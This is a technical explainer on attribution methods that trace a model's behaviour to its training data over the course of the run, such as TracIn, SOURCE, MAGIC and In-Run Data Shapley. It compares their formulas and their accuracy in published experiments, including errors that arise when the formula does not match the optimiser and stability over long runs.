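Matlin and colleagues propose using attribution to find properties that useful texts share, then testing whether new texts with those properties improve a model. The test should include a comparison with simpler selection methods given the same total compute, including the compute spent finding the properties. If criteria found through attribution can't beat text classifiers or selection by perplexity in that comparison, they accept that their proposal fails.

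## Methods that follow the training run, and their errors

The unrolled formula estimates the effect of one exposure from the example's gradient at that step and the curvature of every later update. Applying it exactly requires the parameters from every step of the run. Bae and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the largest model they knew of with exact unrolling had about 300,000 parameters. Methods for larger models leave out or approximate parts of the formula, and some measure a different quantity as a result.

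### TracIn

Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced TracIn in 2020. Training on example $z$ at step $t$ lowers the query's loss by roughly the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. In its ideal form, TracIn adds up these products over all the steps that used $z$. Saving the parameters at every step is usually impractical, so the common version uses a few checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, q) = \sum_{k=1}^{C} \eta_k \, \nabla \ell(\theta_k, q)^\top \nabla \ell(\theta_k, z)$$

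Here $C$ is the number of checkpoints, and a positive score means the example helped. The inputs are the checkpoints and their learning rates. The method computes one gradient per training example at each checkpoint, so six checkpoints take about six times as much computation as gradient similarity at the final model.

TracIn drops the curvature terms. Each gradient product describes how an update would change the query's loss immediately, and later training may undo that change. The checkpoint version also scores every example at every checkpoint, whether or not the model trained on it around that time, so two copies of an example always get the same score. Bae and colleagues note that it is unclear how TracIn's scores relate to the effect of removing data, although the method has worked well for finding mislabelled examples and choosing fine-tuning data.

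A related method, HYDRA, records when the model trained on each example. It multiplies the example's gradient at that step by the query's gradient at the end of training. Its fast version treats the curvature between that step and the end of training as zero.

### SOURCE

SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues developed, keeps the curvature but summarises it. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient, average Hessian and learning rate as constant within each one. If segment $j$ has $K_j$ steps, an average learning rate $\eta_j$ and an average Hessian $H_j$, the fraction of an earlier parameter change that survives the segment is

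$$S_j = \exp(-\eta_j K_j H_j)$$

Suppose a segment of training has 100 steps and a learning rate of 0.1. If the parameters differ at the start of the segment, only about 0.005% of that difference ($e^{-10}$) remains at the end in a direction with curvature 1, while about 99% remains in a direction with curvature 0.001.

Training on an example within segment $j$ has an expected effect of

$$r_j = (I - S_j) \, H_j^{-1} \bar{g}_j$$

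where $\bar{g}_j$ is the example's average gradient in that segment. The estimated parameter change from removing the example is then

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{L} S_L \cdots S_{j+1} \, r_j$$

for $L$ segments. With a single segment, this is roughly a damped influence function.

SOURCE needs checkpoints from each segment, the learning rates and the number of steps, but not the step at which an example appeared. It estimates the average effect over random batches, so, like TracIn, it gives two copies of an example the same score if they appear in the same stage of training. Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints and usually three segments. With the EK-FAC approximation, SOURCE then takes about six times as much computation as an ordinary influence function, or three times if the developer first averages the parameters within each segment.

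The next table gives the linear datamodeling score (LDS) on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing photographs, for a network trained close to convergence. The right-hand column averages the scores from ten training runs, except for TRAK, which combines models in its own way.

| Method | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| HYDRA | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence function | 0.30 | 0.45 |
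| SOURCE, averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

SOURCE with one run did about as well as influence functions with ten. HYDRA's low score suggests that using the exact training steps doesn't help much if the method leaves out curvature.

Bae and colleagues also tested models that had not converged. They corrupted 30% of the targets in two datasets and trained for only three epochs. TracIn now had a higher LDS than influence functions, and SOURCE had the highest. In linear models, SOURCE's advantage over influence functions was also largest after a few epochs and shrank with further training.

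In the multi-stage test of SOURCE, a network trained first on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then on digits rotated by 30 degrees. The task was to predict how removing images from the first stage would affect the final network's behaviour on the 30-degree digits. A second version used photographs, cartoons and sketches in the first stage and paintings in the second. SOURCE could attribute behaviour to the first stage separately, while influence functions and TRAK had to treat both stages as one dataset. Across the unconverged and two-stage tests, SOURCE with one training run typically had a higher LDS than the other methods with ten runs.

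These were small models, and during the pretraining of a large transformer, gradients and curvature may change too quickly for a few segments to represent them. More segments would help but require more computation.

### Data value embedding

Wang and colleagues, who named trajectory-specific leave-one-out, keep a separate term for every step. For each example $z$ used at step $s$, their method computes the part of the unrolled formula that doesn't depend on the query and stores it as a vector $e_s(z)$, called the data value embedding. This vector is the parameter change that the formula predicts if training skips $z$ at that step. Its dot product with the query's gradient at the final parameters estimates how much the query's loss would rise. Once the embeddings are stored, scoring a new query requires only its gradient and one dot product per embedding.

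To avoid computing each Hessian, Wang and colleagues approximate it from the gradients of the examples in the batch. The embedding then satisfies

$$e_s(z) = \eta_s \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z) - \eta_s \sum_{t=s+1}^{T-1} \sum_{z' \in B_t} \big( \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z')^\top \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z) \big) \, e_t(z')$$

The calculation works backwards from the last step, where the embedding is the learning rate times the gradient. At each earlier step, it subtracts a multiple of every later example's embedding. The multiple is large when the two examples' gradients are similar. This subtraction represents later examples replacing what the model learned from an earlier one.

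The method needs the gradient of every example at every step. For a model with 410 million parameters, one gradient at four bytes per number takes 1.6 gigabytes of storage, so one gradient for each of a million training texts would take 1.6 million gigabytes. Wang and colleagues therefore store compressed gradients, built from quantities that ordinary training already computes.

### MAGIC

MAGIC, which Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom introduced in 2025, computes the derivative without approximating the curvature. It gives every training example a weight, treats the whole training run as a function of these weights, and differentiates the final query loss with respect to all of them. The calculation goes backwards through each update, as ordinary training goes backwards through the layers of a network.

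The derivative exists only if every update is a smooth function of the weights, and it applies only to a fixed initialisation and data order. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee et al.) explains that fixing these removes the randomness that makes ordinary retraining noisy, so a model retrained with the same initialisation and data order is a fair test of the scores.

The result is an exact derivative, but using it to predict the effect of removing an example still requires linear extrapolation from a weight of 1 to a weight of 0. The backward pass needs the state of training at every update, which the program has to store or recompute. One pass scores all training examples for one query, or for the average loss on several queries, and a different query needs another pass.

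### In-Run Data Shapley

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* applies the Shapley value to each update separately. The players are the examples in the current batch, and the utility of a subset is how much the query's loss would fall if the update used only that subset. This requires no retraining, since each subset changes only one step.

If we approximate the query's loss by a quadratic, the Shapley value of example $z$ at step $t$ has a simple form:

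$$\phi_t(z) = \eta_t \, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, q)^\top \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z) - \frac{\eta_t^2}{2} \, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)^\top H_q \sum_{z' \in B_t} \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z')$$

where $H_q$ is the Hessian of the query's loss. The first term is the TracIn product. The second corrects for curvature and splits the interaction between each pair of examples equally, so two examples that push the parameters in the same direction usually reduce each other's credit. Dropping the second term gives a version that takes less computation.

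The program computes these values during training and adds them up for each example. It doesn't need to save the run, but the developer has to choose the query before training starts. By the efficiency axiom, the totals for all examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss, apart from approximation error. The values measure how much each example contributed to that fall at the time of each update, and the formula has no term for how later updates change those contributions.

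### Comparing the scores on a short run

The one-parameter run A from earlier shows how much these quantities can differ. Its parameter starts at 0 and moves to 2, 1, 2.5 and 1.25 as it trains on 4, 0, 4 and 0 with a learning rate of 0.5. Suppose the query is a new observation of 4. The table compares the scores of the two training examples with value 4.

| Quantity | First 4 | Second 4 |
|---|---|---|
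| Actual rise in the final query loss if training skips it | 0.72 | 2.34 |
| MAGIC | 0.69 | 2.06 |
| SOURCE, two segments | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| HYDRA | 5.5 | 4.13 |
| TracIn, at the steps that used each example | 8 | 4.5 |
| TracIn, at checkpoints after updates 2 and 4 | 8.28 | 8.28 |
| In-Run Data Shapley | 6 | 3.38 |

MAGIC's values are slightly too low because it treats the query's loss as linear. SOURCE gives both copies a score close to the average of MAGIC's two values. HYDRA, the exact-step version of TracIn and In-Run Data Shapley all rank the first copy of the 4 above the second, although skipping the second does more than three times as much damage to the final model.

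In-Run Data Shapley is still correct about what it measures, which is the change in the query's loss at each update. The first update lowered that loss from 8 to 2, and the third lowered it from 4.5 to 1.125. But the first update's benefit had mostly faded by the end of training. Data value embedding is missing from the table because its curvature approximation suits cross-entropy and would be badly wrong for squared error.

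### The wrong optimiser

Deng and colleagues divide the errors of unrolling methods into three groups. Configuration errors come from using a formula that doesn't match how the developer trained the model. Algorithm errors come from approximations, mainly the assumption that a small change in the parameters spreads linearly through later updates. System errors come from rounding and hardware.

The largest configuration error came from the optimiser. Data value embedding and most earlier unrolling methods assume plain stochastic gradient descent instead of AdamW. AdamW averages past gradients, so an example continues to affect the updates after its own step. It also scales the step separately for each parameter, so a parameter with tiny gradients can move as far as one with large gradients, but the formula for plain gradient descent predicts that it hardly moves.

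Deng and colleagues corrected this by tracking how removing an example changes the parameters, the running average of the gradients and the running average of their squares. This triples the size of the main matrix in the calculation and roughly triples the computation per step. The usual random projections no longer work, because they mix parameters that AdamW scales separately. The corrected method instead keeps a random subset of the parameters and, for language models, averages the results from ten subsets.

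The table shows the rank correlation between the estimated scores and actual step-specific leave-one-out effects, for models trained with AdamW.

| Model | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.0001 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
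| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00005 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The formula needs to match the optimizer used in training, so the AdamW formula isn't better in general. When Deng and colleagues trained the small fully connected network with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, the plain formula had a correlation of 0.71 and the AdamW formula 0.05.

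### Learning rate and remaining steps

Even with the right optimiser, errors grow with the learning rate and with the number of steps after the exposure. A higher learning rate moves the parameters further at each step, which makes the linear approximation less accurate, and the errors from all the remaining steps accumulate. The GPT-2 experiments show both effects. They used texts of 256 tokens, three epochs and batches of 32, so doubling the number of texts from 512 to 1,024 doubled the run from 48 to 96 updates. These are the correlations for the AdamW formula:

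| Learning rate | 48 updates | 96 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 0.00005 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| 0.0001 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Wang and colleagues had proved that the error of the plain formula can stay bounded no matter how long the run is. Their proof requires the highest learning rate to shrink as the run gets longer, but here it stayed the same.

Deng and colleagues tested the scores on small image networks at three learning rates. At all three, the scores ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly near the end of a run. They also derived an estimate of the error in each example's score that requires no retraining. On those networks, the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error. A developer could use it to decide which scores to trust.

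The same trade-off affects data selection. Deng and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier by drawing 64 candidate images at each step and keeping the 32 that should most reduce the validation loss $K$ steps later. A small $K$ misses longer-term effects, while a large $K$ accumulates more error. The best $K$ they tried was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. In experiments with images and language models, selecting data during the run with a short horizon worked at least as well as scoring examples over a completed run and then retraining on the best ones.

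### Following a model as it learns arithmetic

Lee and colleagues tested MAGIC on much longer runs in *MathaMAGICal*, using language models with 86 and 152 million parameters. They mixed web text with arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, simple facts such as "88 * 2 = 176", verbal instructions and short pieces of code. The training data included problems that required multiplying and then adding, but none that required adding and then multiplying. The test consisted of 200 problems of the second kind.

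On a full run of the smaller model, nearly 45% of MAGIC's scores were infinite or undefined. As MAGIC worked backwards, the size of its derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% growth multiplies a number by about $10^{53}$, while a standard 32-bit number can't exceed about $3 \times 10^{38}$.

Lee and colleagues then limited the size of the derivative during the backward pass, which left the trained model unchanged. All the scores were now finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, neither distinguishable from chance. With only 12 retrained subsets per seed, the test couldn't rule out a modest correlation, but it gave no reason to trust the scores.

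The scores were much more accurate over short windows of training. For the larger model, they restarted training from four checkpoints, trained for 100 steps on new blocks of text and computed scores for those steps only. To check the scores, they retrained from each checkpoint 48 times with the data in the same order, each time leaving out a random 1% of the window's blocks. The median LDS was 0.99 in three windows and 0.86 in the fourth, which began as the skill was appearing. Gradient similarity at the starting checkpoint reached only 0.21 and 0.13 in the two windows where they tested it.

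The safe window length depended on the model and the training settings. For the smaller model with 256 blocks per step, 100-step windows had an LDS of 0.57 to 0.94. The LDS fell to 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400. Windows with 512 blocks per step reached 0.97 to 0.99, but they lasted only 25 steps, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of batch size from that of length. Lee and colleagues had also planned to test SOURCE, but it exceeded a 24-hour limit before finishing its first segment.

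The rankings of individual blocks didn't carry over to other runs, and they also differed between queries in the same run. In one window, correlations between the rankings for different arithmetic problems ranged from 0.08 to 0.42.

The patterns by type of data did carry over, but they changed as the skill formed. The table shows how common each type was among the most helpful 5% of blocks, relative to its share of the window's data. Chance would produce a value of 1.

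| Problems solved at the start of the window | Worked examples | Simple facts | Verbal instructions | Code | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 2.83 | 2.13 | 0.96 | 1.20 | 0.22 |
| 17 of 200 | 2.64 | 2.14 | 1.21 | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| 89 of 200 | 2.10 | 2.40 | 1.15 | 1.51 | 0.21 |
| 174 of 200 | 1.44 | 1.63 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

Worked examples were most prominent before the model could solve any test problems, and simple facts became more prominent as accuracy rose. Once the model solved most of the problems, the differences between types narrowed. Worked examples may have been prominent partly because their format matches the test.

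A short window also can't show how earlier training prepared the model. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained one model on code and another on web text, then trained both on the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The model that started with code solved 130 test problems, and the other solved 26. Scores for windows within the arithmetic phase were accurate for both models (LDS above 0.99), but they couldn't attribute the difference to the first phase, which lay outside those windows.

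### When opposite effects cancel

Worked examples were common among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, so their average score was close to zero. But when Lee and colleagues removed all the worked examples and trained for eight epochs from the checkpoint where the skill was appearing, the model solved none of the test problems. When they removed the same number of random blocks instead, it solved 148. The near-zero average therefore didn't mean that the model could do without worked examples.

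Effects can also cancel over time, as in the earlier case of "dog" and "sparrow". TracIn sums its products over all checkpoints, so an example that first helps and later harms can get the same score as one that never had any effect.

*Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem inside a model. A looped transformer passes its internal state through the same block of layers several times before it answers. A training example can help with early passes and harm later ones, and an ordinary TracIn score adds the two effects. The paper's method gives a separate score for each pass, and these scores sum exactly to the block's TracIn score. Each pass's score is still a sum over training checkpoints, so it doesn't show when in training the influence arose. A developer can also split TracIn by checkpoint, by keeping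 each checkpoint's product separate.

In MAGIC and SOURCE, by contrast, every term refers to the final model, so a total of zero means that slightly changing the example's weight throughout training would leave the final loss about the same. If the example appeared more than once, an early exposure may still have raised the final loss while a later one lowered it.

The methods differ in how much of this detail they return:

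| Method | Usual result | Finer detail available |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | One total per example | A product for each checkpoint |
| SOURCE | One total per example | A value for each segment |
| Data value embedding | A value for each step that used the example | |
| MAGIC | One total per example | A value for each step, if every exposure has its own weight |
| In-Run Data Shapley | A value for each step, usually added into a total | |

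In *MathaMAGICal*, each window went through its blocks twice, so each MAGIC score combined two exposures. In a single-epoch run with no repeated texts, a text's total score equals its score at the one step where it appears.

Methods that value an example separately at every training step still measure each effect at only one later point. This point is normally the end of the run for data value embedding and MAGIC, and immediately after the update for In-Run Data Shapley. To see whether the effect of one exposure grows or fades, a developer has to measure it at several checkpoints. Wang and colleagues propose "influence checkpointing" for this, which computes the embeddings for several end points in parallel.
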